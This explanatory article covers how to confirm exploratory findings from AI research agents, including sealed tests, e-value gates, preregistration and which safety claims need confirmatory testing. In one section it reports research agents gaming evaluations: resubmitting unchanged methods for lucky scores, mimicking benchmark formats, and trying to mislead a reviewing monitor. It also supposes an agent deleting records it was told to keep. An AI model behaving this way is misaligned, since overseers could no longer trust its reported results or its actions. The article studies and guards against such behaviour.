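If the true success rate were above 4.7%, 96 failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 99% confidence that the rate is at most 4.7%, just under the 5% limit that Ning and colleagues had set. Success may still be possible, since with a true rate of 1%, all 96 attempts would fail about 38% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 459 failures in a row.

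Two audits with real data gave this result. In each, the agent had to fill in a table of performance scores for 16 versions of a data-analysis program. It started with two of the values, measured eight more and predicted the remaining six. The fresh agents had only the two starting values, and none of the 96 in either audit matched the score. This is unsurprising because they knew so much less, so the audits are better evidence that the procedure works than that the agents discovered anything difficult. When Ning and colleagues let new agents take real measurements, 9 of 30 reached the target in one audit and 16 of 30 in the other.

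The protocol also limits how often a claimant can try. Suppose each audit has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a worthless claim. A claimant who starts 50 independent audits and reports only the passes would have about a 39% chance of at least one false approval ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). Under the protocol, the claimant divides a fixed error budget among the audits in advance, and every audit that starts uses its share, even if the claimant abandons it. With a total budget of 5%, the claimant could start five audits at 1% each, and the chance of any false approval would be at most 5%.

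This works only if someone other than the claimant counts the starts. Ning and colleagues assume that a claimant may try to cheat, so they want an independent authority to approve the question, hold the sealed test and secure the records before the run begins. They had no such authority for their own audits and collected and checked the records themselves, so they issued no formal certificates.

### Who should write the plan?

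Even when the test data is perfectly sealed, the plan for the test can be bad. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that a scientific question rarely determines a single analysis. After a long search, an agent knows which measure makes its method look best, and it can write that measure into the plan without having seen any test data. The method may then pass the test fairly but do little for the purpose people care about.

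An obvious remedy is for a human expert to write or approve the plan. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The post summarizes a randomized trial that tested this assumption.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyze data with an AI coding agent. The participants had to estimate how much an advisory program helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis required four decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use, and each had two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent argued honestly for that option,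 and the participants didn't know its preference had been assigned.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In their explanations afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

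These participants were analyzing data, so applying the result to people who approve plans for sealed tests requires a further inference. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. Still, a signature on a plan normally counts as a second, independent opinion, and in this trial a coin flip decided most of what the experts would have signed. The trial's own plan also had a weak time stamp, because KIberblick reports that the researchers registered it after the first 17 participants had started.

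Keeping agents out of planning could make matters worse. In the same trial, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026). Expertise may help people use an agent more critically, though. Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals complete a data-science assessment with an agent (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026). Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they got less done.

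Changing the order of work could also make a reviewer more independent. In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. A reviewer could write down the main measure and the threshold for success before reading the agent's draft, then ask the agent for the strongest argument for each alternative. Replacing the reviewer with a second copy of the same model would probably add little independence. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

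## How is an exploratory finding promoted to a confirmatory test?

A search can leave an agent with hundreds of scored ideas, when there may be enough fresh data to test only a few. Promotion is the step in between, in which someone selects a finding, freezes it and sends it to a confirmatory test. Researchers have proposed several procedures for this. They differ in detail, but together they suggest six steps:

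1. Select a finding from the search.
2. State the claim and the smallest effect that would be useful.
3. Freeze the method, the analysis and the rule for success.
4. Plan a test large enough to detect an effect smaller than the one seen in the search.
5. Run the test on fresh data.
6. Report the outcome, whatever it is.

### Selecting a candidate

The candidate with the best search score is often a good choice. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve programs that predict material properties, such as stiffness and refractive index. The agent made 701 attempts across seven searches, each limited to changing one part of the program, such as the input features or the type of model. The researchers froze the winner of each search and scored the winners once on data the agent had never seen. For nine of the ten properties, the candidate with the best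 search score also scored best on the new data.

The exception was the energy needed to peel a layer off a crystal. The selected change had reduced the average error from 42.85 to 38.79 during the search, but on the new data its error was 26.11, compared with 25.53 for the original program. This property had only 128 new cases, so the reversal could be noise. Without the new data, Ning and colleagues would have counted the winner of another search as a gain, because it improved predictions by 1.4% on average during the search. On the new data, it made them 3.0% worse.

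A good average can also hide a large drop in performance on an important part of the problem. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent that worked on the wildfire component of an ecosystem model. It produced two serious candidates with overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference well within the noise. But in boreal forests, the higher-scoring candidate's regional score fell by 0.086, while the other's fell by only 0.004.

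Srinivasan and Paragiri ran a separate monitoring program that could overrule the agent. After each evaluation, the program sent a summary of the evidence to a second language model, which judged the candidates on their regional results. The second model rejected the top-scoring candidate, and the run accepted the other one. The monitor could also restart an agent that had stopped too early. In one run it made the agent try combinations it had skipped, but the original model was still the best.

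An outside reviewer may help because an agent that has spent the whole search raising one score is less likely to notice that the score is misleading. A detailed prompt that required regional checks didn't stop an agent working without the monitor from damaging the boreal regions. However, the clearest evidence comes from a single run, and the reviewer was the same model as the agent, so the two may share blind spots. Nobody has measured how often such a review leads to a better choice. If the reviewer sees only search data, it can reject a candidate for any reason without biasing the later test on fresh data.

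### Stating, freezing and sizing the claim

A claim such as "the new method is better" is too weak, because a large enough test can detect a difference too small to matter. Vaccaro's template therefore lets researchers include a minimum effect size in the decision rule. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a study of ways to identify language models, one preregistered hypothesis passed its test even though the effect was only 1.2 percentage points, which the study describes as negligible.

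Freezing has to cover everything that could change the result, and automated tests can check that it does. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of automated strategy discovery, used tests to check that each experimental condition differed from its comparison condition only in the declared way, and that the code read its fixed constants from the original calibration record instead of a retyped copy. The researchers also audited each stage and committed the audit report before starting the next. They dated and explained the few changes they made after the freeze. Tests like these catch accidental changes, but they don't show whether the frozen plan was sensible.

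A researcher should size the confirmatory test for the smallest useful effect rather than for the gain seen in the search, which is usually inflated because it is based on the best of many scores. The researcher then doesn't have to guess how much of the gain was luck. Suppose the search suggests that a new method improves the score by one standard deviation of the scores across training runs. A t-test at the 5% level would need 17 runs of each method to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time. If half of the apparent gain was luck, the same test would detect the true effect only about 29% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 64 runs of each method, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

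The report should include every frozen hypothesis. *Contagious Fingerprints* gives results for 23 preregistered tests, of which 17 confirmed the hypothesis and six did not. In one stage, only one of four hypotheses passed, the one concerning a negligible effect. A reader who saw only the successes would think the hypotheses held up better than they did. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for brain-imaging research, applies the same principle to crashes and excluded cases, keeping them in the record so that they still count in the denominator.

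### One promotion per finding

If an agent may test the same finding repeatedly, it will eventually pass by luck. The simplest protection is to allow one test.

Mehmet İşcan used this rule in a series of studies on what helps small language models that write code after a program fails. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), İşcan turned unplanned patterns from an earlier study into preregistered hypotheses and tested them with new random seeds and newly generated programs. The test covered 290 cases in which none of eight earlier attempts had passed the public tests. In 25 cases, the model succeeded when it started again from scratch but not when it was shown its failed code, and the reverse happened in seven. In 21 cases, it succeeded when it was shown the failed code with facts about the error but not when it was shown the code alone, and the reverse happened in three.

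*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), the July follow-up, states the rule most explicitly. A researcher may promote an exploratory effect into a preregistered set of tests at most once, with a frozen hypothesis, new seeds, new outputs and a separate record. The exploratory results never count toward the confirmation. In the June study, the new data were only partly fresh because the models wrote new programs for the same programming problems. İşcan therefore claims that the effects hold for new outputs but doesn't claim that they hold for new problems.

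In the July study, İşcan tested whether information about the error helps because of its content or merely because the prompt looks different. He compared real error information with placebos that had the same layout but no useful content. The plan required the model to solve at least five more of 40 hard cases with the real information than with each of two placebos. It solved 10 with the real information and 12 with one of the placebos. İşcan also trained the information into a model's weights. The trained model solved eight cases, the same as the untrained model, while a placebo version trained on mismatched errors solved 10.

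The plan included a second stage on hidden tests, which İşcan would open only if the first stage succeeded. The first stage failed, so the hidden tests stayed closed. Forty cases were enough to detect differences about as large as the thresholds, so the plan specified in advance that a smaller difference would mean the study had "failed to confirm" the effect, not that it had refuted it. İşcan also kept a record of another method's promising gain of six percentage points and of the later audit, in which the gain disappeared once both methods had the same number of attempts.

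A test with 80% power misses one real effect in five, and under a single-promotion rule those effects can't be tested again. It is also hard to tell when two findings are the same, so an agent could change a few words in a prompt, present the result as a new hypothesis, and test it again. An alternative is to allow further tests but require stronger evidence each time.

### Evidence-Gated Research

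In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) proposes such a procedure for agents that repeatedly replace their best model with a better one. Each replacement influences what the agent tries next, so a false improvement can misdirect the rest of the search. Guo calls the current best model the incumbent and the proposed replacement the challenger.

The procedure measures evidence with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the balance of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the challenger is better. If the challenger isn't better, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A large balance is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

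For each challenger, the procedure works as follows:

1. The agent builds the challenger using search data, and freezes it before anyone looks at the evidence for the decision.
2. In each environment declared in advance, such as clean images and noisy images, a program compares the challenger with the incumbent on fresh examples and computes an e-value.
3. The program takes the smallest of these e-values.
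4. The challenger replaces the incumbent only if the smallest e-value reaches a threshold.

After $m$ examples, the e-value for one environment is

$$E_m = \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 + \lambda Y_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is the challenger's gain on example $i$ minus the smallest useful gain, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the share of the balance that the gambler bets. Take $\lambda = 0.3$ and, for simplicity, set the smallest useful gain to zero. Each example that only the challenger gets right multiplies the balance by 1.3, and each one that only the incumbent gets right multiplies it by 0.7. Thirty wins and ten losses give $1.3^{30} \times 0.7^{10} \approx 74$. Guo averages over eight bet sizes fixed in advance, so nobody has to guess the best one.

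The program may check the balance after every example and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold. Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly would raise the false-positive rate, but the guarantee for an e-value holds whenever the program stops. The guarantee also holds for the smallest e-value across environments. If the challenger fails to deliver the required gain in even one environment, the e-value for that environment averages at most 1, so the smallest e-value does too. The drawback is that slow-growing evidence in one environment can keep the smallest e-value below the threshold even when the challenger is good.

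The threshold for candidate number $t$ is

$$q_t = \frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, $R_{t-1}$ is the number of challengers adopted so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ divide the error budget among the candidates and add up to at most 1. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, use the weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ in their simulations. With these weights and a false discovery rate of 5%, the first candidate needs an e-value of $1/(0.05 \times \tfrac12) = 40$.

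| Candidate | Adopted so far | Threshold | Straight wins needed when λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| 10th | 0 | 2,200 | 30 |
| 10th | 2 | 733 | 26 |
| 100th | 0 | 202,000 | 47 |
| 100th | 2 | 67,333 | 43 |

The threshold rises because later candidates get a smaller part of the error budget. It falls after an adoption because the procedure limits the share of adoptions that are false, and one false adoption out of three is a smaller share than one out of one. Because e-values grow by multiplication, the tenth candidate needs only twice as many straight wins as the first to reach a threshold 55 times as high. Guo's experiments use weights that shrink more slowly, which lowers the thresholds late in a long search.

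### What happens when the evidence shapes the candidate

The guarantee requires freezing the challenger first, as Guo showed in a simulation of 100,000 trials with a threshold of 20. In each trial, the agent could choose among 64 variants, none of which had the required gain in both environments, so any variant that passed was a false positive.

| Procedure | False passes |
|---|---|
| Freeze one variant, then collect evidence | 0.052% |
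| Collect evidence on all variants, pick the best, and count the same evidence | 3.802% |
| Pick the best in the same way, then start again with fresh evidence | 0.063% |

Using the same evidence both to choose a variant and to test it made false passes about 73 times as common. Choosing a variant this way did almost no harm when the agent then discarded the evidence. Guo therefore treats any version whose prompt, settings or weights were changed after seeing the evidence as a new candidate, which must restart at an e-value of 1 and use the next threshold in the sequence.

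Even the 3.8% rate is below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, because requiring success in every environment makes the test conservative. The simulation shows how the error arises, and Guo warns against reading the figures as estimates of the risk in real use.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one piece of evidence. When Guo grouped the data into clusters of very similar observations and treated each observation as independent, a challenger with no useful gain passed 73% of the time. Combining each cluster into one observation reduced that rate to 1.3%. An agent could easily make the mistake of treating similar observations as independent by counting 20 answers to the same question as 20 separate results.

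The procedure can save data by testing the environments in turn. If the challenger doesn't reach the threshold in the first environment, the program collects no evidence in the second. Guo compared this with always testing both, using 600 pairs of small neural networks. The decisions were identical, but testing in turn reduced the average number of observations per candidate by 56%, from 1,600 to 702.

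All of this evidence comes from simulations and small benchmarks, including a standard set of handwritten digits and an artificial dataset of 40,000 examples. None of the experiments used a language-model agent, and Guo lists fully agentic searches among the tests still to be done.

### How Anthropic tested its agents' alignment methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used several of the same steps with real research agents. The study, published by Anthropic in August, covered ten kinds of undesirable behavior in small open models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored training methods, each of which took about 30 minutes to run on one processor.

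Before each run, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method, the reasons for it, the data and the settings. The system froze this paper before anyone saw the result, so the agent couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards. A monitor checked the code against the paper, and the scoring program accepted only the exact version the monitor had approved. These papers weren't full preregistrations, since their listed contents don't include a prediction or a threshold for success. They were an accurate record of a search that was still exploratory.

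Chen and colleagues then used three sets of measurements:

- The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks for each behavior and tried to raise them.
- The researchers took the leading methods and chose the one that did best on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen.
- They tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

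Chen and colleagues used the score on the unseen benchmark to choose the method, so they treat that benchmark as a validation set and Petri as the test. Many papers would have presented the benchmark score as the final result. Chen and colleagues also warn that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upward, which matters for their comparison with human researchers, who submitted ideas but couldn't refine them.

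The chosen methods reduced the undesirable behavior on the test in almost every combination of behavior and conversation length, and the improvements largely carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is much stronger evidence than the search scores alone. Still, Petri is another artificial measure, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

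In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores to guide its search. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated because Petri also guided the search.

A second monitor searched all 1,601 agent trajectories for cheating and flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, and some fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a resubmission of one that already worked well, reached the top three for its behavior, and none was the method the researchers reported. The monitor might have missed some cases, so the true rate could be higher. Chen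 and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A single-promotion rule prohibits resubmitting an unchanged method. Here resubmission could distort the ranking, but a lucky score on the search benchmarks would not have helped a method in the Petri audit.

### What strict gates lose

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for brain imaging that controls whether an agent may report a finding. The agent writes a plan, the system freezes it, and ordinary code applies five checks. These cover how many tests the agent tried, differences between scanners and sites, sample size, whether reasonable alternative analyses agree, and whether the finding replicates in a separate group of people. Under the strictest standard, a finding must pass all five. Checks that reject many false findings will also reject some true ones.

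Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 deliberately flawed claims, all of which it should have rejected. None passed the strictest standard, while language-model judges and simple statistical rules accepted between 23% and 38%. The judges often approved findings that could be explained by differences between scanning sites, even though they had information about those differences.

The strictest standard also withheld 30 of the 51 claims that the scientific literature supports (59%). Of those 30, 26 failed to replicate in the second group of people, and most also failed the check for multiple tests or for alternative analyses. Some of these published effects may be false or much smaller than reported, and others may be real but too small to find in the available data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so 59% is an upper limit on the share of true findings lost only if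 the literature is right about all 51.

On the 31 supported claims that every method could assess, the system's strictest standard accepted 48%. A panel of language-model reviewers also accepted 48%, an ordinary significance rule 52%, and a single language-model judge 55%. The extra strictness therefore excluded many flawed claims while rejecting fairly few additional supported ones.

Small test sets were a bigger problem when Wei and colleagues rechecked findings on new data. Of 65 claims that had passed all five checks, only 16 passed them again. Thirty-nine failed the sample-size check, and 22 of those passed the other four. Whoever sets data aside for confirmation has to set aside enough to detect the effect they are looking for, or the test will reject good findings whatever the results are.

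In Guo's main simulation, the two main versions of Evidence-Gated Research made no false adoptions in 5,000 searches, but they adopted only 20% to 25% of the challengers that were truly better. A simple rule based on average gains in both environments adopted 87% of the better challengers, and only 3.4% of its adoptions were false. It also ended with a better model, which scored 0.705 compared with at most 0.657 for the Evidence-Gated versions. But these searches had only 20 steps. With 500 challengers and no real improvement among them, repeated testing without a stricter threshold produced at least one false adoption in 99.9% of simulated runs.

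Results from real language-model agents are more favorable to strict gates. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, had agents revise their own prompts, memory and tools to get better at answering questions and writing programs. When the agents accepted every change that raised the score, 46% of the accepted changes made them worse. With an e-value gate called TRUST, 2.8% did. The agents using TRUST also ended with better scores, on average 24.8 percentage points above where they began.

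TRUST is more permissive than Guo's gate in that it requires evidence only that a change does no serious harm, not that it is an improvement. It also reuses validation examples and corrects for the resulting bias. Gao and colleagues prove that TRUST limits harmful changes only if the bias is no larger than the correction assumes, and the user has to choose that assumed limit. TRUST is therefore a good way to guide a search, but a claim that others will rely on still needs a test on fresh data.

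A gate's performance also depends on how it divides its error budget. *PACE* (2026) describes a gate that tests each change separately, without a stricter threshold for later ones. In one experiment with a single real improvement, the gate accepted it at every setting and made no false acceptances. A rule that controlled the false discovery rate on a fixed schedule missed it entirely at the 1% level. Separate tests may be adequate for a short search, but the run of 500 challengers suggests that their errors build up in a long one.

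Better rules can recover some of the lost findings while keeping the guarantee. When a finding has more evidence than required, Xu and colleagues apply the excess to later candidates. On New York taxi demand records, this increased detections within known unusual periods from 8 to 16. In one of Guo's simulations, replacing the threshold rule with a newer one raised the share of real improvements adopted from 62% to 89%, and false adoptions remained below 0.1%.

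### After a failed test

A failed confirmatory test can mean that the effect doesn't exist, that it is smaller than the test could detect, or that something went wrong in the experiment. In all three cases, the original result stays in the record. The agent's options then depend on whether it wants to retest the same claim or test a changed one.

Wei and colleagues let an agent revise a failed analysis within strict limits. The agent may add a missing control variable, refine the outcome or examine a permitted subgroup, but it may not remove a control variable or change the main question, the predicted direction, the datasets or the pass marks. Each revision adds to the number of tests the analysis must correct for. If a revision passes on the old data, the system labels it exploratory, freezes it and tests it on data not used in the revision.

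One failed claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The scans had been processed with four different versions of the software, and the version used was associated with age, so a software change could have produced part of the apparent effect of age. When the system reported this problem, the agent proposed two acceptable revisions that adjusted for the software version. Both passed on the old data and then on the new data.

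Most repairs were less successful. The researchers gave an agent 215 rejected claims and told it which checks each had failed. It found 70 revisions that passed on the old data, but only 17% of those tested on new data passed there. The rate fell to 7% when the agent was told only that the claim had failed. A repair that works on the data that exposed the problem therefore still needs confirmation on new data. The system in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) likewise requires fresh held-out data for any revision guided by held-out results.

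Under Guo's procedure, a repaired method may be tested again as a new candidate, but it must meet a higher threshold. If the first candidate fails to reach an e-value of 40, the next needs 120 and the one after that 240. In the earlier betting example, reaching those thresholds takes 15, 19 and 21 straight wins, so the extra evidence required is modest. The larger burden is usually the fresh data that each attempt uses up.

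İşcan's rule is stricter, since an effect that fails its one test can't be tested again. It suits a project that can't reliably count its attempts, because a threshold that depends on the number of tests is useless if some go unrecorded. If the project has an independent log, Guo's approach discards fewer true findings. It could even allow a second test of an unchanged method, as long as the data are new and the test counts as another one in the sequence.

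A staged plan can save fresh data when a method fails. İşcan's hidden tests remained unopened after the first stage failed, so they were still available for another hypothesis. An agent could likewise try a promoted method on a small part of its fresh data and stop if the result fell below a limit set in the plan. It would then add the used examples to the search data and keep the rest sealed for the next candidate.

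## Which safety claims need a sealed test?

Each sealed test uses up fresh data and reviewers' time, so a developer can't run one for every claim it publishes about a model. Safety claims differ in how easily a selective search could distort them and in how much harm a false claim could do before anyone corrects it.

### Three possible rules

The broadest rule would require a sealed test for every published safety claim. The closest proposals ask for preregistration but don't require the data to be sealed. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for evaluating any AI system. Evaluators register their goals, design and plan, and may revise them later if they document the changes. *Reproducibility* (2025) considers a preregistration mandate for AI research viable if publishers and reviewers agree to it, but warns that it can lengthen projects and add stress. Vaccaro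 wants conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration, and reviewers to treat unregistered results as exploratory or preliminary.

Current practice is far from this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI evaluations, has a field for whether a test's developers published a plan before building it. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the scheme, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding application for a tool that would make such plans checkable.

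A narrower rule would seal only the claims that decide whether to release a model or rely on a safeguard. Kaur (2026) comes closest to this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which recommends that developers register the kinds of harm they will test for, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy. Kaur doesn't exempt other claims, so the narrower rule extends this recommendation.

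Developers already make some claims of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers tests of whether a model helps people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Experts grade plans written with and without the model, and the improvement counts as material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. A developer who decides what is "large enough" after seeing the grades can choose the result, and pressure to release quickly is a reason to do so.

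*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes the narrower rule at work on a safeguard. The developers of a monitor for a language-model agent first ran it in "shadow" mode, where its verdicts had no effect. Switching it on would let it lower quality scores and alert a person. Since the people making that decision had also built the monitor, they registered three conditions before reading the shadow data:

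- The monitor has no unfixed, systematic pattern of false alarms.
- It has made at least one confirmed detection, or its record is clean.
- It makes almost no calls to a language model on quiet days.

A monitor that had never detected anything could meet the second condition, and the developers acknowledge that its value would remain unproven. Meeting all three conditions would therefore justify turning the monitor on, but not claiming that it works.

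The third rule would require no sealed tests and rely on other researchers to repeat the work. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, come closest to this position, though they don't argue against preregistration. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require researchers to provide enough material for others to check their safety claims. They also cite a proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues for a conference track devoted to refutations and critiques.

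Replication can find errors that a sealed test can't, such as a bug in the scoring code or a badly worded question. It works well when a mistake does little harm before it is caught, as with most research findings. But it is a poor basis for releasing a model, because millions of people may be using the model before anyone replicates the result. The broad rule, by contrast, uses up scarce fresh data on many claims that nobody will act on.

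The narrower rule avoids both problems, but researchers can't always predict which claims a release will depend on. A developer might cite an exploratory result a year after its publication. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore judge a claim by how others are likely to use it, whatever its authors intended. For sealed tests, this standard would let a researcher publish an exploratory result, labeled as such, but require a confirmatory test before anyone used it to justify a release.

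### What one failure shows

A claim that a model can fail in a certain way has the least need for a sealed test. Suppose an agent deletes records it was told to leave alone, and does it again when someone else repeats the experiment. This shows that the failure can occur, however many harmless runs came before. The claim holds even if the researcher searched for a week and picked the most alarming case, because it isn't about how typical the failure is.

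Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If a procedure mistakenly reports a reproduced failure with probability $\varepsilon$, such a report multiplies the odds that the model can fail this way by about $1/\varepsilon$, or a hundredfold at a 1% error rate. But a long search gives the scoring program more chances to make a mistake, so whoever repeats the failure should look at what the model actually did.

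One failure shows that a model can fail, but much less about how often it does. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model fails at some rate or at half that rate, using 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the higher rate is 1%, it predicts about five failures, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence. If the higher rate is 0.01%, one failure is about 26 times as informative as none, because seeing no failures was likely under either hypothesis.

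### How many clean trials show that a failure is rare?

If a model fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the test must be large enough that a model failing at that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

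The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 such trials, and ruling out 0.01% takes almost 30,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Even a system that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of 0.14%, or about one in 700.

If even one of the 2,995 trials fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and a test that allows for one failure needs about 4,740 trials. The plan therefore has to specify the number of trials and the response to a failure. Otherwise a developer could change the model slightly after each failure and start again. With 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, as in the earlier example of 20 useless training changes.

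The scoring rule matters just as much, because reclassifying one borderline answer can turn a failed test into a clean one.

The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to them. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,995 trials are worth only about 880. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but even mild clustering clearly weakens a clean record.

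Anthropic's report on Claude 2 has a related problem. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, and four prompts produced at least one response judged worse than a standard refusal. The report doesn't give the number of bad responses among all 1,640, so readers can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad, which matters more to users.

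Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, an organized attempt to make a model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark aimed at a failure rate of 0.1%. To know that a campaign is this good, the developer must try it on a model known to be unsafe. If it succeeds just as often against acceptable models, a failed campaign doesn't help distinguish the two. A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the last.

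Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a researcher needs about 3,700 prompts per model. If both rates were ten times lower, the researcher would need about 37,000. Testing whether a safeguard works usually means making this kind of comparison between the same model with and without it. The researcher also has more choices to make, since there may be dozens of versions of the safeguard and several ways to measure its effect.

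### Five types of safety claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues list five main types of safety claim about frontier models. The first two columns of the table are theirs, and the last two are based on the reasoning above.

| Type of claim | Example | What could distort it | What to fix before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark | Choice of prompts and judge | Fresh prompts, the scoring rule and the required refusal rate |
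| Alignment reduction | Training cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | Choice of the best method or measure from many | Both models, the measure and the smallest useful reduction |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no CBRN uplift above the threshold | Weak attempts or a movable threshold | The threshold, the effort and a check on a model known to be dangerous |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Testing attacks that the developer trained against | Types of attack that the developer hasn't seen |
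| Risk-card summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Choice and weighting of the evidence | The component tests and a rule for combining them |

Not every number in these categories needs a sealed test. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish a descriptive claim, such as a benchmark score, from a normative one, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. They would apply their standard when authors use an abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a deployment decision, or to claim that a model has crossed a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. They would also apply it to any paper that reports a test for CBRN uplift, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, so that authors couldn't avoid scrutiny by wording their conclusions cautiously. The same distinction would work for sealed tests. A developer can report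 a 94% refusal rate as a description of one benchmark, but should test it on new prompts before using it to justify a release.

Their proposal has three levels of disclosure. Authors normally publish the prompts, code and scoring rules. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel examines them instead. If that is also impossible, the authors may mention the result as context but may not use it to claim that a model is below a risk threshold. Disclosure alone wouldn't reveal how many other prompt sets the developer had tried. The confidential panel could also hold the data for a sealed test, though Vishwarupe and colleagues don't propose this.

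### A preregistered, blinded safety evaluation

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is an unusually detailed example of a preregistered safety evaluation. Developers usually test a model by sending it a prompt and scoring the reply, but many products run the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools or divides up its work. Gringras asked whether safety scores still hold inside a scaffold.

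The study tested six leading models on 2,617 items covering social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. One let the model use simple tools, one had a second copy criticize the answer, and one, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers. After exclusions, 60,112 responses remained. A program scored the 81% that were multiple-choice, and a language model judged the rest after software removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them.

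Gringras had registered a margin of two percentage points within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. The tool and critic scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by an average of 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, but its effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

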